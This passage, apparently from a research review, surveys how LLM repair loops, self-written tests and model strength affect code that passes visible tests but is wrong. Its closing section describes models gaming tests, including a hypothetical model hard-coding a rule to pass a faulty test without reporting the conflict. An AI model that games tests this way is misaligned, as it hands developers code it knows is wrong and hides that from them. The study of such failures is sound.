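Showing a model its failed program did less harm when the model's first attempts were better. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20 percent of tasks at first, lost 13.8 points relative to resampling when it saw the failed program and the notice. Qwen 7B, which solved 71 percent at first, lost 1.9 points. Across six configurations, the correlation between first-attempt success and the change relative to resampling was 0.96, although two of the six are the same model at different numerical precision. The copying was about equally strong at all three Qwen sizes. Verma therefore suggests that anchoring does less harm as models improve because a good model's failed attempt is usually a better starting point.

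None of this measures hidden errors. Verma took the failing inputs in the feedback from the same tests that decided the final score, so a program that passed them counted as correct even if the repair fitted those tests too narrowly. The experiment shows that small models solve more tasks by resampling than by repair, but it doesn't show which method has the higher false-acceptance share.

### Why the failed attempt comes back

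*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the copying more directly in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Many agents call outside tools, such as a database search, and add failed calls and their error messages to the prompt. Gumaan calculated how likely a model was to write a call before and after that call's failure was added to the prompt. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

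The record of a failure contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment. In logarithms of probability, the total change splits exactly into two parts:

change after failure = change after neutral acknowledgment + difference made by the error message

The models repeated the failed call mainly because its text was in the prompt, which accounted for 83 percent of the effect. A clearer error message would therefore not have helped much, and telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help either. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect.

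Deleting the failed call altogether made repetition worse. Gumaan's models always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same call again. Resampling needs some randomness in how tokens are chosen, which Verma's experiment had.

Test output may still help small models, even if it only offsets the harm done by showing them the failed code. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 task-model combinations in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four more attempts, and solutions also had to pass hidden tests. The models solved 8 cases when shown only the failed code, 26 when also given facts from the test run, and 26 with resampling. When İşcan replaced the facts with the same number of generic bullet points, the models solved 15 fewer cases. This disagrees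 with Verma's finding that real feedback did no better than a bare notice, but İşcan's result changed direction in a small additional sample. The value of test output for models this small therefore seems unsettled.

### Stronger models gain more from repair

Repair compares better with resampling when the model is larger. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave four models up to five attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval exercises, and had them either repair the failed code using the error message or resample. Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8 percent by repair and 79.9 percent by resampling. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3 percent by repair and 90.9 percent by resampling, and Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6 percent by repair and 86.0 percent by resampling. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7 percent either way. All four models used fewer tokens with repair.

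The comparison is not quite fair, because only the resampling attempts used random token choice. A few exercises also account for most of the differences. But the result fits Verma's trend, and repair clearly worked for the more recent Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually fixed 73 percent of the exercises it failed at first, compared with 30 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

Arimbur also found that models fixed about 77 percent of failures caused by an undefined name, but only about 45 percent of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message makes an undefined name easy to find, whereas fixing a wrong answer may require rethinking the method. Like Verma, Arimbur used the same tests for feedback and for scoring. These were HumanEval's original tests, which often passed wrong code in the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, so some of the apparent repairs may still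 be wrong.

### Editing one part or starting again

A developer who repairs a program usually looks for the faulty part and leaves the rest alone. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tried this with models of 26 to 32 billion parameters. The method gives each line a suspicion score:

score = *n*_f ÷ √(*N*_f × (*n*_f + *n*_p))

Here *N*_f is the number of failing tests, and *n*_f and *n*_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. A line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs gets a score of 1. The model then rewrites only the highest-scoring lines. It is given the rest of the program but not the test output.

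Each method got 16 attempts at each of 177 failed programs. Fresh attempts were right 10.1 percent of the time, edits to the suspicious lines 4.4 percent, and edits to a randomly chosen section of the same length 1.1 percent. Edits to the suspicious lines reproduced the removed text exactly 48.9 percent of the time, while fresh attempts reproduced the failed program only 10.2 percent of the time. Anchoring therefore affects mid-sized models too, at least when they have to fit new lines between old ones. Allowing longer edits cut exact copying to below 5 percent, but edits still did worse than fresh attempts.

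Jha found the same with a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, but not with Gemma-4-26B. The method is also hard to use in practice, because Jha needed extended tests to find enough suspicious lines, and an ordinary retry loop wouldn't have them. With only the public tests, Jha could apply the method to 44 programs, too few for a clear result.

Starting again may also break parts that were right. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, three of the four wrong fixes that passed the tests had rewritten much of the program. Four cases are too few to show that rewriting causes hidden errors.

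### When there is no visible failure to repair

The most important result in Jha's paper for hidden errors is that, of the 488 programs from three models that failed the full tests, 212 (43 percent) passed every public test. A retry loop using the public tests would have accepted those 212 immediately, before any repair or resampling, so this result has little to do with how models edit code.

That 43 percent is the fraction of wrong programs that pass the tests, not the false-acceptance share. It still limits what better repair can achieve, because only better tests would have triggered a second attempt at these programs.

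Telling a model that its code passed all the tests can make it less likely to fix the remaining faults. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) covers programs that encode statistical models, including faults that ordinary unit tests can't detect. Language models fixed 36 percent of these faults when they got no feedback, but only 27 percent when told that all the unit tests had passed. They fixed 46 percent when given feedback from a calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. Passing tests may likewise make agents less likely to find remaining faults when they review their own code.

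Repair can also move a failure from one check to the next. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) had models write configuration files for Amazon's cloud on 186 tasks. Each file went through a check that its settings exist, then a trial plan of the resources, and finally a check against the task's requirements, which Jouini calls policies. After up to three repairs, GPT-4o's failures fell from 27 to 8 at the first check and from 19 to 7 at the second, but rose from 9 to 14 at the policy check.

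After repair, more files passed the first two checks and reached the last one, so more could fail it. The share of these files that violated a policy rose from 9 of 140 (6.4 percent) to 14 of 171 (8.2 percent). A team that used only the first two checks would have falsely accepted all 14. It would probably have accepted more than 14, because Jouini's loop also tried to repair policy failures and that team's loop would not.

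For the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, however, the proportion of policy failures fell from 20% (21 of 106) to 13% (17 of 134). So repair doesn't always raise the proportion of later failures, and a visible policy check gives the model a chance to correct them.

Some of GPT-4o's remaining failures came from missing information. When Jouini put the full text of the policies into the prompt, policy failures after repair fell from 14 to 3. A stronger model without that text might have got the same settings wrong, so the hidden errors may not all come from using a cheap model.

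### Patches that passed only after refinement

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether repair produces hidden errors. The study used 449 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, a model wrote a patch, and a separate tool used the same model to write a test from the issue description. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. If it didn't, a loop revised the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. The hidden tests came from the project developers' own fixes.

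With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first attempt, and 50 of them (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. The loop then got another 22 patches to pass, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests.

| Model | Wrong among patches that passed at once | Wrong among patches that passed after refinement | Wrong among all accepted | Delivered-error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
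| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 11.1% → 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) | 12.9% → 15.8% |

In one case, the issue was that the administration pages in Django, a framework for building websites, displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation. Claude's first patch failed the generated test, which checked a single simple value, and the refined patch passed. The refined patch fixed the reported problem, but it showed administrators a blank placeholder in place of any value that couldn't be converted to JSON. The hidden test required the page to display the value itself.

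For Claude, refinement delivered 8 right patches and 14 wrong ones that the developer would otherwise have seen as failures. If nothing but harm and benefit matters, refinement is worthwhile only when a wrong patch does less than 57 percent as much harm as a right patch does good. The net gain was 5 right patches, because one of the 8 issues already had a right patch that the generated test had rejected, and on two other issues the loop replaced a right patch with a wrong one.

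Good tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ahmed and colleagues gave the loop the developers' own tests for each issue. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed those tests, 13 (5.8 percent) still broke something that had worked before, as did 22 of the 194 passing GPT-4o patches (11.3 percent).

### Harder tasks or the feedback itself

Refinement starts only after a patch has failed, so it is used on harder issues. In the invented workload, that alone made third-attempt passes far more likely to be wrong than first-attempt passes. The rise from 22 to 64 percent could have the same cause, so it doesn't show that refinement itself makes patches three times as likely to be wrong.

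Faulty tests could also cause this. If a generated test checks for the wrong behavior, a correct patch fails and enters the repair loop, where only an incorrect patch can pass. Test output makes this worse because it shows the model exactly which wrong behavior to produce. The two correct patches that Claude's loop made incorrect look like examples.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of feedback by hiding the test from the model. In one version, they told the model whether the test had passed and gave it extra information, such as which line of code was probably faulty. In another, they told it only whether the test had passed.

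| Information in the loop | Claude: wrong among newly accepted | GPT-4o: wrong among newly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| Pass or fail and extra information | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Pass or fail only | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

If fitting the code to the visible test were the main cause, hiding the test should have lowered these percentages. Instead, it mostly lowered the number of accepted patches, including correct ones. This suggests that harder issues and faulty tests are the main causes, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real effect of the feedback.

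Of Claude's 22 newly accepted patches, 14 were wrong, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 80 percent for the error rate. Even the lower end is well above the 21.8 percent error rate for Claude's patches that passed at once, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample can't show whether seeing the test is worse than seeing only a pass or fail, or whether Claude's refined patches are better than GPT-4o's. To separate the effect of feedback from the difficulty of the issues, someone would have to resample patches for the same issues against the same fixed tests and compare the results with repair. Ahmed and colleagues didn't make that comparison, and their loop also rewrote the test for 4 of Claude's newly accepted patches and 6 of GPT-4o's.

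GPT-4o had the higher false-acceptance share before refinement and delivered fewer correct patches (118, against Claude's 179), which is consistent with claim 1. But this comparison is also limited, because each model's patches were checked with tests it had written itself, and GPT-4o may have done worse because its tests were weaker. The results are therefore little evidence for or against claim 3, which requires the same visible tests for both models.

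*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) illustrates how easy it is to mistake the effect of hard tasks for harm from feedback. An agent from the company Verdent solved 76.1 percent of a set of GitHub issues on its first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If attempts were independent and all issues equally hard, it should have solved 98.6 percent within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the prompt, which would mean that each retry succeeds only 11.3 percent of the time. Yang's model fits the result almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the model has one adjustable number and only one result to fit. Another agent, USEagent, made each retry from scratch, with no failed attempt in its prompt, yet it also solved far fewer issues in five attempts (49.5 percent) than the same calculation predicts (86.7 percent).

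Agents that write their own tests as they work have similar trouble. In *EGSS* (2026), an agent tested and refined its own patch in 440 of 500 runs on GitHub issues, and 157 of those runs (35.7 percent) still ended with a wrong patch. Self-written tests may also make repair less effective. *VIBEPASS* (2026) reports that models told that a program was faulty repaired it 58.6 percent of the time on average without tests, but only 51.8 percent when they first wrote their own test.

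### How quickly repairs stop helping

Most of the benefit of repair comes early. In experiments by Kiecker and colleagues, the first repair raised the completion rate of a code translation tool by 32 percent relative to its starting level, and no later repair raised it by more than 1.5 percent. A simple loop for writing tests improved for longer. Its completion rate more than tripled after the first repair and almost doubled after the second, but the fifth repair added only 6 percent and the tenth added nothing.

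The largest jump in completion rate came when the original prompt didn't include the tests. OpenCodeInterpreter's rate rose by 871 percent after the first repair, compared with only 4.6 percent when the prompt did include them. The tasks were short exercises from MBPP, whose descriptions often omit details such as the function's name, and the model probably learned those details from the first failed run. In such cases test output supplies part of the task, and a model that follows it closely is doing what the developer wanted.

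The models' completion rates drew closer together with the other tools as well as in code translation. For most of the tools, this shows only that weaker models caught up on the checks the tool ran. The models can still differ greatly in false acceptances, as in the invented workload. The code translation results are better evidence that weaker models can catch up, because Kiecker and colleagues scored every step with a held-out test suite. But they ran most configurations once and did not report how many programs passed the visible tests and failed the held-out ones.

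Success rates on successive attempts can also show when feedback helps. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) reports a model's results on 225 programming exercises. Its fast mode solved 38 percent on the first try and 60 percent of the remaining exercises on the second. If the attempts were independent, the rate should fall as the easier exercises drop out, so the second try must have had some advantage, most likely the output of the first. The rate then fell to 38 percent on the third try and 20 percent on the fourth. Switching the same model to its slower reasoning mode for the fifth try raised the rate to 46 percent, even though the fast mode had failed each of the 28 remaining exercises four times.

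## Which errors the tests let through

A retry loop can fix only the errors that make a visible test fail, and 212 of the 488 wrong programs in Jha's experiments passed every public test. The number of errors that stay hidden therefore depends heavily on what the tests check.

The problem is older than language models. Early repair tools searched through large numbers of small edits to a faulty program and kept an edit if it made the tests pass. Qi et al. (2015) and Smith et al. (2015) pointed out that such a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong. Researchers call this overfitting because the patch fits the tests but fails on new cases. Later tools tried to filter out overfitted patches by generating extra tests or comparing how the program ran before and after the patch. Unlike the early tools, a language model reads the task description, so it may write the right code even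 where no test checks for it, but a retry loop still accepts any code that passes the tests.

### What ordinary tests leave out

Most tests make one call at a time, with a small, ordinary input, on a machine under little load, and compare the returned value with the expected one. Errors that appear only under other conditions get through, and more tests of the same style won't catch them.

The simplest errors that tests miss are those that appear only on rare inputs. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to make the Django framework reject an argument of the wrong type. Its first patch checked the type only if the argument wasn't empty, so Django still accepted an empty list. A test with a non-empty list would have passed despite the error. But a separately written test happened to use an empty list, and the model corrected the patch.

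Features that work separately can also fail together, so the hidden tests for the SpecBench database combine commands that the visible tests run one at a time. Nobody can test every combination, since even twenty on-off options form 190 pairs and more than a million possible settings.

Some programs give correct answers on small inputs but run too slowly on large ones. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve programming-competition problems. In one problem, the input included a number, and many programs repeated a step that many times when a single calculation would have been enough. They ran out of time when the number was large. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four of the models and none came from the strongest models, so a stronger model does help with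 this type of error.

Concurrency errors appear only when two things happen at once. Suppose a shop has one lamp left and two customers order it at the same moment. Both requests check the stock, find one lamp and sell it. A test that places the orders one after the other always passes. Tests that depend on timing are also unreliable. In *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote test inputs with delays of 49 and 51 milliseconds for code with a 50-millisecond deadline. The results could vary from run to run, so correct programs sometimes failed.

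A test of a security rule has to try what the rule forbids. On three tasks in earlier work by Chen and colleagues, the programs had to log in to a service again before making a request, but they reused an old access token instead. The tests ran against a stand-in for the service that accepted the old token, so the programs appeared to work.

Finally, a function can return the correct result and still do something unexpected elsewhere. A new version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, made a memory buffer eight times larger, and this changed the size of the pieces that programs upload data in. Every upload call still succeeds, so only a test that inspects the pieces would detect the change.

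### Missing checks

Developers often judge tests by line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Line coverage can't reveal a missing check, because it only counts lines that were written. Tests could easily run every line of the faulty deletion function without trying an empty list.

Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, used a language model to extract 20,729 expected behaviors from the documentation and code of ten popular Java libraries, then looked for tests of each one. At least 17.5 percent had none. For example, one method is supposed to return the same empty array every time. Its only test runs all of the method's code but checks just that the array is empty. Most of the untested behaviors belonged to methods with more than 90 percent line coverage. More than half belonged to methods that also scored above 90 percent in mutation testing,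 in which a tool makes small changes to the code and counts how many of them the tests detect. These libraries are well maintained, so the gaps in ordinary company software are probably larger.

Models, including strong ones, also leave out such checks. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave models short requests for small functions, leaving out some rules for special cases. For example, one request was for a function that limits a number to a range, with no rule for when the lower limit is above the upper one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests, with varying amounts of information about the rules. Thirty of the first drafts of the functions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were faulty.

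| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 of 30 |
| The request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The request and the full rules in a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request and a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

Having the list of rules helped the tests catch many more errors, but writing more tests made little difference. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the list, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 errors.

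They also ran the larger Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote 24 drafts, and the tests in this comparison came from a writer given only the request and the instruction about edge cases.

| Model that wrote the code | Faulty drafts | Caught | Missed | Right after up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 62% |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 62% |

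Opus wrote fewer faulty drafts than Haiku, but more than twice as many of them got past the tests. After repair, all three models were right equally often. With one test per rule, all three were right 100 percent of the time, so Haiku with those tests did better than Opus without any (54 percent).

This is evidence against claim 3, but only for one type of error. Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks with missing rules, and even a very capable model can't know a rule it hasn't been given. On eight other tasks, where the algorithm was the hard part, they found no errors in 45 programs. The comparison also covers only eight tasks, with three drafts each.

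A full specification does not always produce good tests either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30 percent of faults, even when the models received explicit specifications and inputs that trigger the faults. Haeri and Ghelichi's rules probably worked so well because each described one behavior of a small function and could be turned directly into a test.

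### What one well-chosen input can do

Chen and colleagues measured how much difference a single test can make. They built 73 tasks around updates to the programming language Python, to Node.js and to SQLite, a small database program. In each task, a short business program that worked on the old version has to do the same job on the new one. Some updates cause an obvious error, but others only change a result. One makes a priority level print as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH". Another makes Python add decimal numbers more accurately, so the totals no longer match those in a company's ledger.

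In the main experiments, the models assembled repairs from prepared fragments instead of writing code freely, which allowed the researchers to run every possible repair. The visible tests used typical inputs that a developer would try first. The researchers judged whether a repair was right using a hidden contract, a set of further inputs with requirements for the output and for any files the program leaves behind.

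On the 52 tasks in the main analysis, tests with typical inputs let through 41.0 percent of wrong repairs. Chen and colleagues then added one edge input per task, based on the official release note, to test the change it describes. With that input, the tests let through 6.5 percent of wrong repairs and still rejected only 1.0 percent of right ones. For 15 updates added after the researchers first observed the effect, the share of wrong repairs let through fell from 47.1 to 6.1 percent.

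These percentages are shares of the wrong repairs. They differ from false-acceptance shares, which also depend on how often a model's repairs are wrong. The 41.0 percent figure depends on which wrong repairs the fragments allow. It fell to 27.8 percent when the researchers expanded the collection from 405 to 1,491 fragments, because most of the added wrong fragments failed even on typical inputs. With the edge input, the figure was 4.5 percent.

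Finding the false-acceptance share requires looking at the repairs that models actually chose. Each of four models made 456 attempts and could revise a repair once if it failed the visible tests, so the procedure is a retry loop with at most two tries. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest on these tasks. The shares are calculated from Chen and colleagues' counts of right and wrong repairs.

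| Model | Typical inputs: right / wrong accepted | False-acceptance share | With edge input: right / wrong accepted | False-acceptance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 268 / 98 | 26.8% | 270 / 24 | 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 320 / 71 | 18.2% | 353 / 8 | 2.2% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 354 / 49 | 12.2% | 368 / 7 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 398 / 22 | 5.2% | 408 / 7 | 1.7% |

When the tests used only typical inputs, the false-acceptance share fell steadily as the models got stronger. All four models had the same tasks, tests and number of chances, so this is some of the clearest evidence for claim 1, and it also supports claim 3. But adding the edge input removed most of the difference between the models. With it, gpt-oss-20b had a lower false-acceptance share than GPT-5.6-luna had without it. The models could see the edge input while working, so it probably helped them find the right repair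 as well as blocking wrong ones.

A single edge input still misses some errors. Chen and colleagues added wrong fragments that reproduced the old output on the typical inputs. Of 297 wrong programs built with these fragments, 31 also passed the edge input. Some had a limit that was slightly off, and others applied an exception too broadly. GPT-5.6-luna then wrote up to three further inputs per task from the release note. Of the 297 programs, 24 passed these further inputs, and 10 passed both these and the edge input. Catching those 10 would probably require testing values on either side of each documented limit.

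### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

Assembling fragments is very different from ordinary programming, so Chen and colleagues also had three models write whole programs. Each model attempted each of the 52 tasks four times, or 208 attempts per model, with no retries. The models saw only the typical input, and the researchers ran the programs on the edge input afterwards. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with typical inputs to the result with the edge input added.

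| Model | Wrong programs | Share of wrong programs that passed | False-acceptance share | Delivered-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% → 11.4% | 21.0% → 6.0% | 12.0% → 2.9% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% → 11.3% | 30.1% → 7.6% | 22.6% → 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% → 48.1% | 8.8% → 6.4% | 8.2% → 5.8% |

The count of wrong programs excludes those that crashed on the typical input. The share that passed is averaged over the software updates, and the false-acceptance shares are again calculated from the published counts.

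GPT-5.6-luna was the strongest of the three models and wrote the fewest wrong programs. With typical inputs alone, it also had the lowest false-acceptance share and the lowest delivered-error rate. The edge input caught most of the other models' wrong programs but fewer than half of GPT-5.6-luna's. With the edge input added, GPT-5.6-luna delivered 12 wrong programs, compared with 9 for qwen3.6-35b-a3b and 6 for gpt-oss-20b. Its false-acceptance share was about the same as theirs because it also delivered many more correct programs (176, compared with 109 and 94).

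A stronger model may not get rid of hidden errors, because the mistakes it still makes tend to be harder to catch, as Iyengar found with GPT-4o and Vicuna on HumanEval. A better test can therefore help a weak model more than a strong one. This can reduce the difference in how many errors the two models deliver, or even result in the stronger model delivering more.

The evidence is thin, though. GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs involve only nine software updates. Each task was attempted four times, so three difficult tasks could account for all 12 of the wrong programs that passed the edge input. Chen and colleagues decided in advance not to draw formal conclusions from fewer than 20 updates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall from 71.3 to 48.1 percent runs from 4 to 49 percentage points, and reaches zero if one disputed task is left out. The models also ran with different amounts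 of reasoning: high for GPT-5.6-luna, low for gpt-oss-20b and none for qwen3.6-35b-a3b.

GPT-5.6-luna is the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and Chen and colleagues had no flagship model write repairs, so their results don't show how a cheap model compares with an expensive one. Haeri and Ghelichi's counts for Opus 4.8 point in the same direction, with 9 of 11 faulty drafts missed, but come from an even smaller sample. Neither team graded how harmful the missed errors would be.

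### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Developers rarely have an edge-case input ready for every change, so coding agents often write their own tests. The usual objection is that a model that misunderstands the task will carry the misunderstanding into its tests. If it doesn't think of the empty list when it writes the deletion function, it probably won't test for it either, and the faulty code will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats this as a common-mode failure, the engineering term for safeguards that fail together because they share a cause.

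The shared cause could be the faulty code, if the model can see it while writing the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and chose the hardest fault to detect for each exercise. Each model then wrote tests, either later in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. The tests caught about 14 percent of the faults when written in the same conversation and 25 percent when written in a new one.

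Konstantinou and colleagues could not explain the difference by the number of tests or by line coverage. They suspect the cause is the tests' expected values. A model given faulty code may work out what the code returns and use that as the expected value. This resembles the anchoring that Verma found in repair. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, didn't solve the problem. Starting a new conversation is easy and helps, but three quarters of these difficult faults still went undetected.

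In longer tasks, a passing self-written test can be very weak evidence that the code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-test, 47.3 percent failed the hidden tests. When attempts at the same stage had different self-test results, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9 percent of the time after a passing self-test and 47.9 percent after a failing one, so the self-tests hardly distinguished correct code from incorrect code. When the previous stage was wrong, only 24.5 percent of stages with a passing self-test were correct, because agents rarely noticed their earlier errors.

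Running the project's existing tests helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B on software issues. The patch was right 60 percent of the time when the agent's first passing test was only a script it had written itself, and 72 percent of the time when the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belong to.

Tests that models write for themselves also reject correct code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification. It ran each suite on a correct program written by a person and, where the model had got the task wrong, on that model's own incorrect programs.

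| Model | Suites that rejected the correct program | Suites that rejected the model's wrong programs | Repositories with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.1% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69.9% | 50.8% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.8% | 83.5% | 20 |

Fable 5's test suites rejected the correct program more often than they rejected Fable 5's own wrong programs, as one would expect if the same misunderstanding shaped both the code and the tests. Fable 5 also had wrong programs in the fewest repositories, so the model with the fewest failures again produced the failures that were hardest to catch. But its 13.0 percent comes from only seven repositories, and the confidence interval runs from 1 to 29 percent. The comparison between each model's two percentages is also rough, because they come from different sets of repositories.

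### A better test writer or a different one

The tests should come from a different model if they miss errors mainly because they share the code's misunderstanding of the task, or from a stronger model if the main problem is that weak models write weak tests. Chen and colleagues' data fit the second explanation better.

In the experiments with fragments, each model wrote up to three test inputs per task before attempting the repair. The old program supplied the expected outputs, so the models could go wrong only by choosing inputs that did not expose errors. With these tests, the number of wrong repairs accepted fell from 98 to 80 for Qwen3-8B and from 71 to 47 for gpt-oss-20b. With the edge input, it fell to 24 and 8, respectively. None of the reductions from self-written tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

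Part of the reason is that weak models often wrote no usable test. Qwen3-8B wrote one for only 30 of the 73 tasks, and GPT-5.6-luna for 71. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the 21 tasks for which all four models had written at least one usable input. On average, a model's own tests let through 16.1 percent of its wrong repairs, and another model's tests let through 18.7 percent. GPT-5.6-luna's tests were best or tied for best whichever model had written the repair. This suggests that skill at writing tests matters more than having a different model write them, but the researchers made the comparison after seeing the results, and it covers only four models.

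Even GPT-5.6-luna misjudged its own tests. Chen and colleagues asked it to mark the inputs for which the old output was still correct, then tested with only those. The share of possible wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0 to 15.7 percent, because most of the inputs the model had excluded were ones that revealed the change.

When the models wrote whole programs, they had to state the expected outputs themselves, and the weaker models often got them wrong. Their tests rejected 65 percent of the correct programs from gpt-oss-20b, 49 percent from qwen3.6-35b-a3b and 13 percent from GPT-5.6-luna.

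Tao and colleagues found that such tests can be worse than no tests. They had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model repair real GitHub issues and varied only where the tests came from. The test writer always worked separately from the repairer, and the repairer could not change the tests.

| Source of the tests | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 57.3% |
| The same Qwen model, after training to write tests | 64.1% |
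| GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 model | 65.3% |
| The project's developers | 69.4% |

The trained test writer started from the same model as the repairer, yet its tests raised the percentage of solved issues nearly as much as GPT-5.6-sol's did. Better tests therefore did not require a different model. But a rise in solved issues does not by itself show that fewer wrong patches passed the tests.

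### How much different models' errors overlap

Switching to another model may also help less than it seems to, because the two models' errors may be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

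Nogueira and colleagues measured the overlap in code. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, and the failures are independent, they should on average have this many failures in common:

expected shared failures = *F*₁ × *F*₂ ÷ *T*

If programs failed independently, two that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests would share one failure on average. In the experiment, 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than this calculation predicts, and on edge cases 72 percent did. Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder for every model, which the calculation ignores. In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by different people also often failed on the same inputs.

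Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, but in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The difference in tasks may explain this. When a multiple-choice question has a wrong answer key, the best models are all marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. In the programming problems, weak models shared simple faults that the strongest models avoided, such as the slow method that failed on large inputs.

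Neither study compared one model's code with another model's tests, but a model that overlooks a case in its own code will probably often overlook it when it writes tests too. Using a different model still helps somewhat. When Nogueira and colleagues took a majority vote among five programs, programs from different models achieved 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24 percent for programs from a single model. But no combination of models was more reliable than the strongest model alone.

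## Gaming the tests, in weaker and stronger models

Wrong code can pass the tests because the full task is too hard for the model, which then builds something that handles little more than the tested cases. It can also pass because the model games the tests, which means it interprets the specification correctly but writes code to satisfy the tests instead. A stronger model should deliver fewer errors caused by inability, but it may be just as likely to game the tests and is probably better at it.

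Suppose the developer of the deletion function mistyped a number in one test. Deleting four of ten customers should leave six records, but the test expects seven, so no correct function can pass it. A model that notices the conflict can report it, or it can add a rule that keeps one customer who should be deleted whenever the function gets that list. With the rule added, all the tests pass, but the developer gets code that the model had good reason to think was wrong.

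### Features that work only separately

Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI ran three coding agents about 2,000 times on the SpecBench tasks. The visible tests in these tasks check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6.

Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with lower MMLU scores did much worse on the hidden ones. Every model had the same tasks and visible tests, so the result fits claim 3 as well as claim 1. The evidence for both is rough because the gap between visible and hidden test scores is not a false-acceptance share, and the models ran in different agents. Strong models also had large gaps, including 43 to 48 points for Claude Code across the three search methods.

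One such gap arose in a database program that passed 100 percent of the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for selecting, joining and grouping data. When a query joined a table of employees to a table of departments and then grouped the result, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added.

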